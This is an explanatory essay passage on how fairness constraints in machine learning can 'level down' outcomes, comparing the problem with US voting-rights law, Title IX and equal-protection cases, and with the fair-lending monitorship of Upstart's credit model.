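
If the system can use group membership, the cutoff rises for everyone in the advantaged group and falls for everyone in the disadvantaged group. Yang and colleagues prove that the rate the rule is meant to equalize can then only rise or stay the same for the disadvantaged group, and only fall or stay the same for the advantaged one. The same holds when the limit on the gap is made stricter. The disadvantaged group's gain can be zero, as it was in the screening example. When the group does gain, its *precision*, the share of selected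 people who belong in the category, tends to fall, because the newly selected people are less likely to belong in it. In lending, for example, some of them will default and damage their credit.

If the system can't use group membership, the rule can harm both groups. Suppose lung cancers show up on scans as clear or faint shadows, and groups A and B have 100 cancers each. In A, 80 are clear and 20 are faint, while in B, 60 are clear and 40 are faint. The software flags every clear shadow, which finds all 140 clear cancers and raises 700 false alarms. It ignores faint shadows, because flagging them all would find the other 60 cancers but raise 4,000 false alarms. It finds 80 cancers in A and 60 in B.

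The hospital now requires the gap to shrink from 20 to 10, and again counts a missed cancer as 20 false alarms. The software could meet this requirement by also flagging half of the faint shadows, which would find 90 cancers in A and 80 in B. That would find 30 more cancers but add 2,000 false alarms, for a net penalty of 1,400. The software could instead stop flagging half of the clear shadows, which would miss 70 more cancers but avoid 350 false alarms, for a net penalty of 1,050. It takes the second option because the penalty is lower, and now finds 40 cancers in A and 30 in B. This halves the number of cancers found in group B, which the requirement was meant to protect.

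Yang and colleagues use the term "masked" candidates for members of the disadvantaged group whose features look more like those of the advantaged group, such as the B patients with clear shadows. Because of this resemblance, the rule penalizes them too. If the software had been given each patient's group, it could have narrowed the gap by missing 10 more cancers in A, without any loss to B.

The paper gives a condition that guarantees each group either loses or stays the same. It uses a ratio for each person, the distance between *p* and the cutoff divided by *v*, which measures the loss from reversing that person's result relative to how much the reversal narrows the gap. If the ratio is lower for every selected person who looks advantaged than for any unselected person who looks disadvantaged, the system only drops people, and the guarantee holds. If it is always higher, the system only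 adds people, and each group gains or stays the same. Otherwise, the system may do both, and the result depends on the data.

These conditions are strict, since the first can hold only if the original system selected nobody who looked disadvantaged, as with the faint shadows. The theorem therefore proves that a perfectly optimized parity rule can hurt the group it is meant to help, but not that this happens often. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lenders from basing decisions on race or gender, so they can't use the version of a parity rule that never harms the disadvantaged group, though medicine sometimes permits it.

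### What tests on real systems have found

Real systems learn from limited data, and their results have often been worse than this theory suggests. *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues, 2022) tested existing fairness methods on image classifiers. The methods narrowed the gaps between groups by making the classifiers worse for every group, especially for the groups they had served best.

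At least two things could explain why the disadvantaged groups lost as well. An image classifier often receives only the image, so it may be unable to set a separate cutoff for each group. Data is also scarce. Rystrøm and colleagues explain that developers need to hold back some data from training to measure and correct a gap reliably, but doing so makes the classifier worse, particularly for small groups.

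In February 2026, Tan and colleagues published a benchmark that tests directly for leveling down. They compared 12 methods on seven sets of images, two of which show skin lesions. In HAM10000, which has about 10,000 images, the researchers compared older and younger patients, and in Fitzpatrick17k, which has about 17,000, they compared lighter and darker skin. In both sets, the software had to recognize malignant lesions.

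For each set of images, they trained models with no fairness rule and chose the one that came closest to the best result seen for each group. They then sorted the fairness methods' models by how each group's accuracy changed from that baseline. The best outcome was a gain for both groups, followed by a gain for the disadvantaged group at the other's expense, and then a loss for both.

Most of the specialized fairness methods did not reliably beat the well-tuned ordinary model. The exception was a form of data augmentation, which trains the software on altered copies of its images. It consistently narrowed gaps without reducing performance. Tan and colleagues also found that routine training choices, such as the learning rate, affected fairness considerably. They criticize earlier studies for comparing new methods with poorly tuned models. The choice of baseline matters here too, since almost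 any method can look like an improvement over a bad enough model.

Russell co-wrote *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* and *OxEnsemble*, so those papers are not fully independent of one another. The benchmark by Tan's group is separate, and its results are somewhat less discouraging. They suggest that developers can often narrow a gap between groups without harming anyone, though usually through better training rather than a special fairness method.

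Leveling down also occurs in online advertising. Under a legal settlement, Meta uses a system called VRS to even out which groups see ads for opportunities such as housing. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) describes tests of VRS with real ads. VRS reduced the differences that the settlement measures but raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw the ads. The settlement has no rule against this. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes simulations in which a parity rule made men worse off without helping women when competition between ads was strong. Requiring the platform to show the same total number of important ads as before prevented this.

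### Setting a floor for every group

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing the maximum gap with *minimum rate constraints*, which set a minimum performance level for every group. Suppose the hospital requires the software to find at least 80 of the 100 cancers in each group. Under the original penalties, the best choice is then to leave A at 90 and raise B to 80. The total penalty is 1,600, compared with 1,610 for setting both groups at 70, and the hospital misses 30 cancers instead of 60.

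The change also raises the number of false alarms in group B from 350 to 650. The share of people called back in B who have cancer falls from about 17 percent to 11 percent, and the other 89 percent go through the worry and extra tests needlessly. A floor of 90 would find 10 more cancers in B but cause another 600 false alarms. A hospital therefore can't choose a sensible floor without deciding how many more false alarms it would accept to detect one more cancer.

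Rystrøm and colleagues tested floors on the same two collections of skin images and on eye scans from patients tested for glaucoma. Their system, OxEnsemble, combines 21 small classifiers that share one image-recognition network. Each classifier trains on a different part of the data and uses a held-back part to adjust its settings until it meets the floor. The classifiers then vote. Because they hold back different parts, the system learns from all the data.

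The researchers think the choice of floor depends on where a hospital will use the system, so they tried floors from 50 to 100 percent recall, found the best accuracy each method could reach at each one, and averaged the results. On Fitzpatrick17k, where the smallest group had only 60 positive cases, OxEnsemble averaged 67.7 percent, against 51.3 percent for an ordinary model. On HAM10000 the figures were 71.1 and 65.7 percent. On the eye scans they instead tested equal opportunity between racial groups. They reduced the gap from 6 percent to under 5 and lost less than one point of accuracy compared with a standard ensemble.

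These averages also give an idea of how many false alarms a floor can cause. About 14 percent of the HAM10000 images show malignant lesions, so software that called every lesion harmless would be right about 86 percent of the time. OxEnsemble was right 71.1 percent of the time on average, so it was wrong about 29 percent of the time. A system that meets a floor of 50 percent misses at most half of the malignant lesions, or 7 percent of all images. If the test images had the same mix, OxEnsemble raised false alarms on at least 22 percent of them.

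Small groups create a further difficulty, because a good result on a few cases may be luck. Rystrøm and colleagues give a formula for how well a system must do in one set of tests to be likely to meet the floor in the next:

required recall = *k* + *z*√(*k*(1 − *k*)(1/*m* + 1/*n*)).

In this formula, *k* is the floor, *m* and *n* are the numbers of positive cases in the first and second sets, and *z* is about 1.64 for 95 percent confidence. For a floor of 70 percent and 60 cases in each set, the system has to find about 84 percent of cases in the first set. With 600 cases in each, 74 percent is enough. Software whose true detection rate is 80 percent in both groups would therefore usually pass for a group with 600 cases and fail for one with 60.

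### When the floor blocks an improvement

A minimum rate constraint is an absolute threshold, so it can also block a strict improvement. Suppose the hospital's radiologists, without the software, find 80 of the cancers in A and 60 in B, with 350 false alarms in each group. The software's original setting finds 90 in A and 70 in B with the same number of false alarms. It is better for both groups, but it doesn't meet a minimum of 80 per group because it finds only 70 in B.

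Lowering B's cutoff would fix this if the hospital could handle the extra follow-up scans. The original setting requires 860 scans. Finding 90 cancers in A and 80 in B requires 1,170, and the passing setting with the fewest scans, which finds 80 in each group, still requires 1,010. If the hospital can do only 900, it has to reject the software or break the rule. Rejecting the software means keeping the radiologists, who miss 60 cancers where the software would miss 40. A regulator who makes the floor a condition of approval therefore leaves patients with the worse service, whereas a developer who uses it as a design target can get as close to it as possible.

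The floor doesn't fully protect group A either. If the hospital could do 1,050 scans, the only setting that passes would find 80 cancers in each group, which is 10 fewer in A than the software could find. Tan and colleagues use a "no-harm" condition that would prevent this by requiring each group's error to be no higher than under the ordinary model. But because that standard is relative, it sets no absolute limit on missed cancers. If the ordinary model finds 70 percent of the cancers in B, a new model that also finds 70 percent passes.

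### Can equality be worth the loss?

The best defense of leveling down is that unequal performance does harm that error counts don't measure. If people in group B learn that the hospital misses three times as many of their cancers, they may reasonably conclude that it cares less about them. Kong (2025), in *What Is the Point of Equality in Machine Learning Fairness?*, argues that most research on fair machine learning focuses too narrowly on how society distributes benefits such as opportunities, because unfair systems can also reinforce a social hierarchy in which some groups count as inferior. Someone who holds this view can accept Parfit's objection to leveling down and still say that equal error rates do people some good, because being treated as an equal is itself a benefit.

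Loss of trust can also cause deaths, because the hospital won't find cancers in people from B who stop attending screening. In the original example, equality meant finding 20 fewer cancers in A. To make up for that, it would have to prevent a loss of 20 of the 70 cancers the hospital finds in B. About 29 percent of the group would have to stop attending to cause a loss that large, assuming that those who leave are as likely to have cancer as those who stay. An effect of that size is possible in a community with a long history of mistreatment, but a hospital would need evidence of it.

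The hospital would also need evidence that this kind of equality restores trust. People in B might not be reassured to hear that their results are as bad as before and that the hospital has made A's worse to match. Raising B from 70 to 80 would leave a gap of 10 but show more concern for B than leveling down does. The defense works only if equality builds trust that improving B's results would not.

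Mittelstadt and colleagues take harms to standing seriously, but they think leveling down can also cause them, through stigma and a loss of solidarity between groups. For example, patients in A might blame B for their missed cancers. Mittelstadt and colleagues don't rule out leveling down in every case, but they think anyone who does it has to justify it with measurement, reporting and analysis, which they found the field wasn't doing. The hospital, for instance, would have to publish each group's missed cancers before and after the change, because the gap between the groups wouldn't show that more cancers were being missed.

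Equality is easier to defend when the loss is small. If a phone's voice assistant works badly for people with one accent, making it slightly slower for everyone else does little harm, and the insult to people with that accent may matter more. In cancer screening, the hospital misses cancer in 20 people it could have diagnosed. Even a strong concern for equal standing would rarely outweigh that while the hospital could still improve the results for B.

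## US voting and college sports law: parity or improvement

US cities that redraw election districts and colleges that run sports teams must follow fairness rules set by law. In both fields, officials and judges have had to decide whether an institution can comply by treating a disadvantaged group better than before, or must treat it equally.

### The New Orleans council plan

Section 5 of the Voting Rights Act of 1965 required some states and localities, mostly in the South, to get federal approval, called *preclearance*, before they changed any voting rule. They had to prove that the change was not intended to deny or abridge anyone's right to vote because of race and would not have that effect. Congress had watched officials replace each discriminatory law with a new one as soon as a court struck it down, and preclearance kept the old rules in force until the new ones were approved. As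 with pesticides, though, the screening applied only to new practices, so most rules that predated November 1964 needed no approval.

Nobody can say whether a change abridges a right without comparing it with something. The choice of comparison decided the U.S. Supreme Court's *Beer v. United States* (1976), a case about the New Orleans city council. Black residents made up 45 percent of the city's population and about 35 percent of its registered voters, but no Black candidate had ever won a council seat. Five of the seven members represented districts, and the whole city elected the other two. After the 1970 census, the council drew new districts:

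| District | Black share of population, old map | New map | Black share of registered voters, old map | New map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 31.6% | 29.1% | 22.7% | 22.6% |
| B | 62.2% | 64.1% | 50.2% | 52.6% |
| C | 40.2% | 35.8% | 24.6% | 23.3% |
| D | 43.7% | 43.5% | 36.3% | 36.8% |
| E | 49.4% | 50.6% | 42.8% | 43.2% |

The number of districts where most residents were Black rose from one to two. But voting in New Orleans split along racial lines, so a Black candidate could expect to win only where most *voters* were Black. Only District B met that condition, and its Black voting majority grew slightly but remained very narrow.

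A federal trial court in Washington rejected the new map. It calculated that Black residents would elect 2.42 of the seven members if seats matched their share of registered voters, and 3.15 if seats matched their share of the population. Under that map, they would probably elect one.

The Supreme Court overturned that decision by five votes to three. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that Section 5 was meant to prevent "retrogression", a worsening in the position of racial minorities. Black voters had elected no members under the old map and would probably elect one under the new map, perhaps two, so the new map could not have the effect that Section 5 forbade. The two citywide seats didn't count against the map, because the city hadn't changed them.

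This no-retrogression rule is a relative standard that uses the status quo as its baseline and protects only minority voters. It is weaker than an improvement standard, since a map that leaves those voters in the same position also passes. Stewart allowed one exception, under which a map that improves on the old one still fails if it discriminates so badly that it violates the Constitution.

### The case for comparing the map with fair representation

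Justice Byron White, dissenting, thought that where people voted along racial lines and lived in segregated neighborhoods, Section 5 required districts that gave Black voters a chance at representation roughly proportional to their population, as far as practicable. In New Orleans, this meant at least three of the seven seats.

Justice Thurgood Marshall, joined by Justice William Brennan, wanted the city to justify the map "in absolute terms". The city could still defend a map that fell short of proportional representation by showing that elections were equally open to Black residents, or by giving a compelling reason for the lines. For example, if Black residents made up 20 percent of every neighborhood, nobody could draw a majority-Black district, so the city would not be at fault for lacking one.

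In New Orleans, most Black residents lived in a band running east to west, and the council's districts ran north to south, cutting the band into five pieces. The staff member mainly responsible for the map testified that his office had drafted at least two satisfactory plans with east-west districts. Marshall found that only one of the city's seven reasons for its choice required north-south lines. Four of the five district members lived near the lake on the city's northern edge, and east-west districts would have made them run against each other.

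Marshall also doubted that judges could reliably tell an improvement from a decline. Moving Black voters into district B raises their share there and lowers it elsewhere. At some point a larger majority stops helping them, because it uses up votes that could have won a second district. A city could also submit its changes a few districts at a time. With 34.5 percent of the voters, Black residents might reasonably expect two of seven seats, but only one of five and none of two.

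The hardest objection for the dissenters was that blocking a slightly better map preserves a worse one. Marshall answered that the old map rarely survives. The New Orleans charter required new districts every ten years, so the council would have to keep drawing maps until it produced one that didn't discriminate, just as an AI developer whose system was blocked could come back with a safer one. The Attorney General had objected to the council's first plan, which had no majority-Black district, and the second plan was better. But the council had started on the second plan before the objection arrived, largely because residents of Algiers, across the Mississippi from the rest of the city, were angry that the first one split them among three districts.

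The delay also did harm. New Orleans held no council elections between 1970 and the 1976 ruling, so Black voters lost the chance to elect even the one member they could have expected. The council members who had approved the map stayed in office throughout the dispute, so they can't have felt much pressure to settle it. A fairer map would then have had only until the next census to make up for the lost years.

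### When the baseline is zero

A no-retrogression rule gives little protection to people who have nothing to lose. In Bossier Parish, Louisiana, about 20 percent of residents were Black, but none of the school board's 12 districts had a Black majority. When the board redrew its map after the 1990 census, the president of the local NAACP chapter proposed a plan with majority-Black districts, but the board adopted a map with none. The Attorney General thought the proposal showed that two majority-Black districts were possible.

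In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Reno v. Bossier Parish School Board* (2000), the map's opponents had conceded that it didn't make Black voters worse off, but they argued that the board had adopted it to discriminate. Five justices held that a discriminatory purpose didn't matter under Section 5 unless the board had intended to make Black voters worse off, so they never decided whether it had discriminated. They also set aside Stewart's exception for unconstitutional maps as a remark that the Court had never used to block a map.

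Justice Antonin Scalia, who wrote the opinion, defended the rule by arguing that if federal officials block a change, the status quo stays in force, "however discriminatory it may be", and it may be worse than the change. Voters who want something better than the status quo could sue under another part of the Voting Rights Act, Section 2, which applies to the whole country and to old practices as well as new ones. In those cases, a court compares the map with a hypothetical alternative based on what the right to vote ought to be.

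In principle, this division of labor is sensible. A quick relative test stops things from getting worse, and a slower test with a higher standard addresses what is already bad. But it depends on the slower test working, and that test puts the burden of proof on the voters. They have to sue under Section 2, whereas under Section 5 the school board had to prove its case before using the map.

The rule has one advantage over the standards that produce baseline drift. Each approved map becomes the baseline for the next, and the rule allows no decline, so any gain is preserved. If Bossier Parish had created a majority-Black district, a later board could not easily have abolished it, though the rule never required the board to create one.

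### Shelby County and Callais

In 2006 Congress made Section 5 stricter by extending it to changes with any discriminatory purpose. In *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013), five Supreme Court justices struck down the formula that determined which places needed preclearance, because it relied on voting tests and turnout from the 1960s and early 1970s. Conditions had since changed a great deal. In Louisiana, for example, the gap between white and Black registration rates fell from 49 percentage points in 1965 to 4 in 2004. The Court left Section 5 standing, but as Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg pointed out in dissent, it is "immobilized" without a formula.

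Defenders of preclearance had argued that it was partly responsible for the improvement, since officials who expect a refusal don't propose discriminatory changes. Chief Justice John Roberts objected that, on this theory, no record, however good, could count against the law. His objection is fair against deterrence arguments in general, including those for the Delaney Clause. But the evidence for deterrence was stronger for voting than for pesticides. Roberts himself gave the Voting Rights Act much of the credit for the progress since 1965, and Justice Elena Kagan wrote in 2026 that a flood of discriminatory voting laws had followed the decision.

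Kagan dissented in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), which changed the comparison under Section 2. Louisiana has six seats in the House of Representatives, and its 2022 map had one majority-Black district. A federal judge found that the map probably violated Section 2 because it lacked a second one. The legislature added one, and other voters sued, claiming that the new map sorted people by race. On April 29, 2026, the Court agreed with them, 6–3. It held that using race in this way could be justified only if Section 2, properly read, required the second district, and that it did not.

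Section 2 forbids giving minority voters "less opportunity than other members of the electorate" to elect the candidates they prefer. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the majority, interpreted the opportunity they are owed as the chance any voter would have under a map drawn using the state's own lawful criteria. Those criteria can include protecting incumbents and favoring one party, because the Court ruled in 2019 that federal courts can't hear complaints about partisan maps. Challengers now have to produce an alternative map, drawn without considering race, that achieves all of the state's legitimate goals just as well. They must also show that voters divide by race in a way that party loyalty doesn't explain. The state is liable only if the evidence strongly suggests that it gave minority voters less opportunity because of their race.

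Kagan described an imaginary state with a circular district that is 90 percent Black, surrounded by five districts that are 90 percent white. Black residents mostly vote for Democrats and white residents for Republicans. The legislature then cuts the circle into six slices and attaches each to a mostly white district, so Black voters can no longer elect the candidates they prefer. Congress had amended Section 2 in 1982 so that results alone could prove a violation, but Kagan argued that challengers would now have to prove what legislators intended, which is nearly impossible.

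Alito denied that the ruling requires proof of intent. He wrote that a state would still be liable if it eliminated every majority-minority district and couldn't give a legitimate reason for rejecting all the maps that contained one. But party advantage is a legitimate reason under the ruling, and the legislature in Kagan's example could easily give it.

The baseline under Section 2 is still a hypothetical map, but the state being sued now supplies most of the map's specifications. The dissenters in *Beer* thought that comparing a new map with the old one was too weak a test for New Orleans. Splitting up the circular district would fail even that test, because Black voters would lose a district they already had. But now that Section 5 is out of use, a state can often leave minority voters worse off than before, unless the evidence points strongly to race.

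### Three ways to comply with Title IX

Title IX, a federal law of 1972, bars sex discrimination in education programs that receive federal money. In 1979 the federal government gave colleges three ways to show that they offer men and women equal opportunities to play sports:

1. The college offers men and women places on teams in numbers "substantially proportionate" to their enrollment.
2. It has too few places for one sex, in practice nearly always women, but can show a history and continuing practice of adding opportunities as their interests and abilities develop.
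3. It has too few places for women, but its present program already fully accommodates their interests and abilities.

A college needs to meet only one of these. The first is a parity standard. The second is a demanding improvement standard, because the college has to keep improving. If women are half of its students and 30 percent of its athletes, it can comply this way only while it keeps adding women's teams. The New Orleans rule had no such requirement, and Bossier Parish could go indefinitely without improving. The third allows a gap to remain as long as there is no unmet demand.

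The leading case on these routes began in 1991, when Brown University stopped funding its varsity teams in women's volleyball and gymnastics and men's golf and water polo to save money. Women made up about 48 percent of Brown's students and 37 percent of its athletes, and the cuts barely changed their share of athletes. In *Cohen v. Brown University*, a federal appeals court ruled against Brown in 1993 and again in 1996. Brown had built nearly all of its women's program in the 1970s and had added only one women's team since, in 1982. The judges acknowledged the early growth but would not treat it as a continuing practice of expansion.

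After Colorado State University dropped women's softball and men's baseball, another appeals court held in 1993 that cutting both programs is not expansion, even if women's share of the remaining places goes up. The Department of Education adopted a similar position in 1996. A college therefore can't meet the improvement standard just by cutting men's places.

Brown also tried the third route. It argued that it only had to satisfy women's interest in sports to the same degree as men's, so that if more men wanted to play, men could have more of the places. The court replied that interest grows with opportunity. Women who had never been offered a team would naturally express less interest in joining one, and a survey of their interest would partly measure the effects of the old inequality. (The same caution applies to any baseline that people's behavior under the status quo has shaped.)

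### Did proportionality cost men their teams?

The appeals court was more accommodating about the first route. It held in 1996 that Brown could cut men's teams until the numbers were proportionate, rather than fund the particular women's teams the trial judge had ordered. Other colleges had already made such cuts, including the University of Illinois, which dropped men's swimming in 1993 but kept the women's team. A federal appeals court upheld that decision. It is disputed whether the proportionality requirement caused most of the losses in men's sports.

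In 2001 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, compared sports at four-year colleges in the 1981–82 and 1998–99 school years. The number of women's teams rose from 5,695 to 9,479. The number of men's teams rose by 36, to 9,149, even though some sports, above all wrestling, lost many teams. The number of male athletes grew from about 220,000 to 232,000. Of the colleges that had added women's teams since 1992, 72 percent had done so without dropping any team.

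The GAO also surveyed colleges that had dropped men's teams. The reasons they gave most often were too little student interest, gender equity, and the need to spend the money on other sports. These answers partly support both sides. Gender equity was a real cause, but money was usually a factor too. A college that blames a federal rule also avoids having to explain why it protected its football budget.

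Defenders of the three-part test have stronger evidence. A Supreme Court decision largely exempted college athletics from Title IX from 1984 until Congress reversed it in 1988. In those four years, the number of colleges with wrestling teams in the NCAA, the main governing body for college sports, fell by 53. It fell by 55 over the next twelve years, when the law applied again. Wrestling was evidently declining for other reasons. Title IX could still have caused particular cuts, and the later decline may have been slower because the teams that survived the 1980s were hardier.

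The Department of Education said in 2003 that Title IX does not require colleges to cut teams and that the department disfavors the practice. But a college can still comply by the first route by cutting teams, because the ratio of male to female athletes improves whether the larger group shrinks or the smaller one grows.

### Equality by withdrawal

The Supreme Court has considered more extreme cases, in which a government treats people equally by denying everyone the benefit. In the early 1960s, Jackson, Mississippi, ran four public swimming pools for white residents and one for Black residents. After a federal court ruled against segregation in the city's facilities, Jackson opened its parks and zoo to everyone but stopped running the five pools. In *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971), the Court upheld the closures 5–4. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the city had treated both races alike, and that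 courts should not strike down an otherwise valid act because of the motives behind it.

White's dissent in that case explains well how leveling down can harm the people it supposedly makes equal. He argued that by closing the pools rather than sharing them, the city expressed an official view that Black people were unfit to swim with white people. It also warned Black residents that they might lose the facilities they had if they challenged segregation elsewhere. The Court moved toward White's position on motive in 1976, when it made discriminatory purpose central to claims of unequal treatment, so a city that closed its pools today for Jackson's reasons would probably lose in court.

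*Heckler v. Mathews* (1984) concerned a temporary rule that protected many retired women, but not men in the same position, from a cut in Social Security benefits. Congress had provided that if a court struck down this exception, nobody would get it, so Robert Mathews, a retired postal worker, could not gain money by winning. The Court let him sue anyway, because discrimination can do serious harm by marking people as inferior, and a court can remedy it by taking the benefit away from the favored group. Mathews then lost, because the Court found that Congress had good reason to protect women who had planned their retirement around the old rules. The Court treated unequal treatment as itself an injury to the person who suffers it, so that ending it benefits someone. This reasoning may resemble the belief that Parfit attacked, that equality is good even when it benefits nobody, but it does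 not depend on that belief.

In *Sessions v. Morales-Santana* (2017), the Supreme Court remedied unequal treatment by withdrawing a benefit from the favored group. Under the law in force when Luis Ramón Morales-Santana was born abroad in 1962, an unmarried American mother could pass on her citizenship if she had lived in the United States for one year. An unmarried American father needed ten years, at least five of them after the age of 14. Morales-Santana's father fell 20 days short of those five years. The Court held that the difference was unconstitutional sex discrimination, but it did not grant Morales-Santana citizenship. Ginsburg wrote that courts usually cure such discrimination by extending the benefit, but concluded that Congress would have preferred the longer requirement, which also applied to married couples. Until Congress acted, the stricter rule, by then five years, would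 also apply to the future children of unmarried mothers.

These decisions let a government equalize by withdrawing a benefit, as long as it treats the groups alike and isn't acting out of hostility to one of them. When a court chooses the remedy, it leans toward extending the benefit but follows what it thinks the legislature would have wanted. Nobody has to show that the withdrawal leaves anyone better off. This also matters outside these cases, for instance when a university takes its lectures offline because the captions fall short of disability law. A legislature can forbid leveling down. Under the Equal Pay Act of 1963, an employer that pays women less than men for the same work may not fix the problem by cutting the men's wages.

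## Upstart's lending algorithm and the search for a less discriminatory one

The laws on voting and college sports compare an institution with its own past or with equal treatment. US law on lending and employment has also compared what an institution did with what it could have done instead. Upstart, whose software assesses applicants for personal loans, let outsiders make that comparison on a working model and publish much of what they found.

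### Three steps in a disparate impact case

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. *Disparate treatment* means treating people differently because of their race, sex or another protected trait. *Disparate impact* means using a rule that looks neutral but harms one protected group more than others, even if nobody intended that. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court applied the idea of disparate impact to an employer that required diplomas and general tests.

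An unequal effect isn't illegal by itself. Courts go through three steps, set out in Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), one of several reports by the law firm that examined Upstart's software:

1. The person suing shows that a practice causes disproportionate harm to a protected group.
2. The lender or employer shows that the practice serves a legitimate business need. For a lender, predicting who will repay usually counts.
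3. The person suing can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same need.

For the first step, analysts often divide one group's approval rate by another's to get the *adverse impact ratio*. If a lender approves 40 percent of white applicants and 34 percent of Black applicants, the ratio is 0.85. Analysts also check whether the gap could be due to chance. This gap could easily be due to chance with 100 applicants in each group, but almost certainly not with 10,000.

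The *four-fifths rule*, a rule of thumb from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, treats a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign. It is not the legal test, so a practice with a ratio of 0.75 can be lawful if it survives the later steps, and one with a ratio of 0.85 can be unlawful. Relman Colfax cites a case against New York City in which the judge found that the plaintiffs had met the first step, although some of the disparities were too small to trigger the rule.

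The third step is the hardest to apply, because neither courts nor agencies have said exactly how well the alternative has to work. Some courts have required the alternative to be "equally effective". The federal housing department rejected that phrase in 2013 and asked only whether another practice could serve the same interests. For years, federal guidance on credit used a standard between those two, which was whether the lender's need could "reasonably be achieved as well" by other means.

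### Better than a traditional model

Upstart launched its platform in 2014. Its model predicts how likely each applicant is to default or to repay early, and partner banks make the loans. By 2020 the model used more than 800 variables, including credit records, education and employment history. Upstart believed that lenders who relied on credit scores were turning away people who would repay but had short credit histories.

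Using education data carried a legal risk because it could put some racial groups at a disadvantage. In 2017 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) gave Upstart its first "no-action letter", stating that its staff had no present plans to recommend action against the model under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main federal law on credit discrimination. In return, Upstart had to compare its model regularly with a hypothetical one that used traditional credit data and no machine learning.

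The CFPB published the results in 2019 in *An update on credit access and the Bureau's first No-Action Letter*. Upstart's model approved 27 percent more applicants, at interest rates that were on average 16 percent lower. For every racial, ethnic and sex group tested, approvals were 23 to 29 percent higher and average interest rates were 15 to 17 percent lower. Applicants under 25 were 32 percent more likely to get a loan, and those with credit scores from 620 to 660 were about twice as likely. When Upstart (2020) applied for a new letter, it reported that its advantage had grown in 2019, to 44 percent more approvals and interest rates 4.79 percentage points lower.

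These are Upstart's own figures, and the CFPB didn't replicate them. Upstart also built the baseline, so a poor imitation of a traditional lender would have made its model look better. In a separate comparison with three large banks, Upstart's model again approved more people for the same losses, but Upstart had to imitate the banks' models too.

Taken at face value, the figures show something close to a strict improvement, since every group got more loans on better terms. This also depends on the model's predictions being right, because a loan that the borrower can't repay is no benefit. But the figures don't show that the groups fared equally. Suppose the traditional model approves 30 percent of white applicants and 24 percent of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.80. If a new model raises both rates by a quarter, to 37.5 and 30 percent, the ratio stays at 0.80 and the gap grows from 6 percentage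 points to 7.5.

The CFPB didn't say which groups were at the top and bottom of the range from 23 to 29 percent. Depending on the answer, the ratio in this example could be anywhere from 0.76 to 0.84. The new model would pass an improvement standard in all these cases, because Black applicants would get more loans than before. It would still raise a concern under a parity standard.

### What the monitor found

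In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that applicants who had attended historically Black or Hispanic-serving colleges paid more for Upstart loans than similar applicants from other colleges. Upstart disputed this. That December, Upstart, the center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund appointed Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. By then Upstart had stopped grouping colleges by their students' average test scores and was grouping them by graduates' incomes, with an adjustment that made minority-serving colleges equal to the others on average. The monitor didn't test the effect of these changes.

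Relman Colfax decided to search for alternatives whenever a group's ratio fell below 0.90, a stricter threshold than four-fifths. It reasoned that a search is worthwhile even when the disparity is modest, because developers can adjust a model and measure the effect fairly precisely.

A threshold can also help the worst-off group. In one of Relman Colfax's hypothetical examples, an alternative model raises the ratio for Black applicants from 0.68 to 0.88 but lowers the ratio for women from 0.99 to 0.98. A rule against lowering any group's ratio would block this change, but the firm would allow it because the ratio for women stays far above 0.90.

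In data from early 2021, only Black applicants had a ratio below 0.90. Women were approved less often than men, but the gap was smaller, and Hispanic and Asian applicants were approved more often than white applicants. The disparity for Black applicants remained in early 2022. The exact ratios are confidential. The monitor found no interest-rate gap large enough to require a search, and no evidence that any single variable was acting as a proxy for race. Lenders outside the mortgage market usually don't know applicants' race, so the monitor had to estimate it from surnames and addresses.

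To find alternatives, the monitor removed different combinations of variables, adjusted the model's settings and retrained it. Most of the resulting models were either much less accurate or no fairer. It examined two more closely:

| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in prediction error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Adverse impact ratios | Higher for Black and Hispanic applicants | At least 0.90 for every group tested |
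| Loans that applicants accept | Up 3.7% | Up 10.5% |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | Down 3.6% | Down 12.2% |
| Predicting defaults | About as good | Misses more defaulters, but wrongly flags fewer people who would repay |

The error score is Upstart's own measure, and its details are confidential. The profit figures are rough because the monitor calculated them as if Upstart's existing model predicted perfectly, so any model that disagrees with it appears mistaken. In fact, all three models predicted more defaults than occurred, and nobody could observe whether the people Upstart had rejected would have repaid.

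Relman Colfax would probably have recommended Model 2, though it hadn't checked whether the model predicted risk less accurately for some groups than others. But Upstart updated its own model before the firm finished, so the firm instead recommended that Upstart apply the same method to later versions.

### How much accuracy must a lender give up?

Upstart adopted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations. The exception was the rule for deciding when a fairer model is accurate enough, as Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024) describes.

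The monitor, Relman Colfax, based its rule on the fact that a model's error varies with the data. After testing Upstart's model on five portions of its loan records, the monitor estimated that repeating the test on similar data would give an average error within 10 points of the first result about 68 percent of the time. Upstart had chosen to use a model whose results could fall anywhere in that range. The monitor therefore thought a court might well accept any alternative whose average error fell in the same range, which included Model 2 but not Model 4.

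Upstart instead compared the two models directly on the same data. Suppose the existing model's errors on five portions of the data are 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120, and an alternative's are 85, 95, 105, 115 and 125. The average rises from 100 to 105, which is within the monitor's range of about 93 to 107. But the alternative is worse on all five portions, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Upstart argued that accepting such losses of accuracy would compromise its business, which depends on investors who are very sensitive to it.

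Upstart's statistical objection has merit. A direct comparison cancels out the variation the two models share, and the spread of one model's results doesn't show whether a steady loss of 5 points matters. The monitor's range also depends on how much testing the lender does. Relman Colfax estimated that it would shrink from 10 points to about 5 if Upstart used 15 portions, as it normally did. A lender that tested more would therefore have to give up less accuracy, which is hard to justify.

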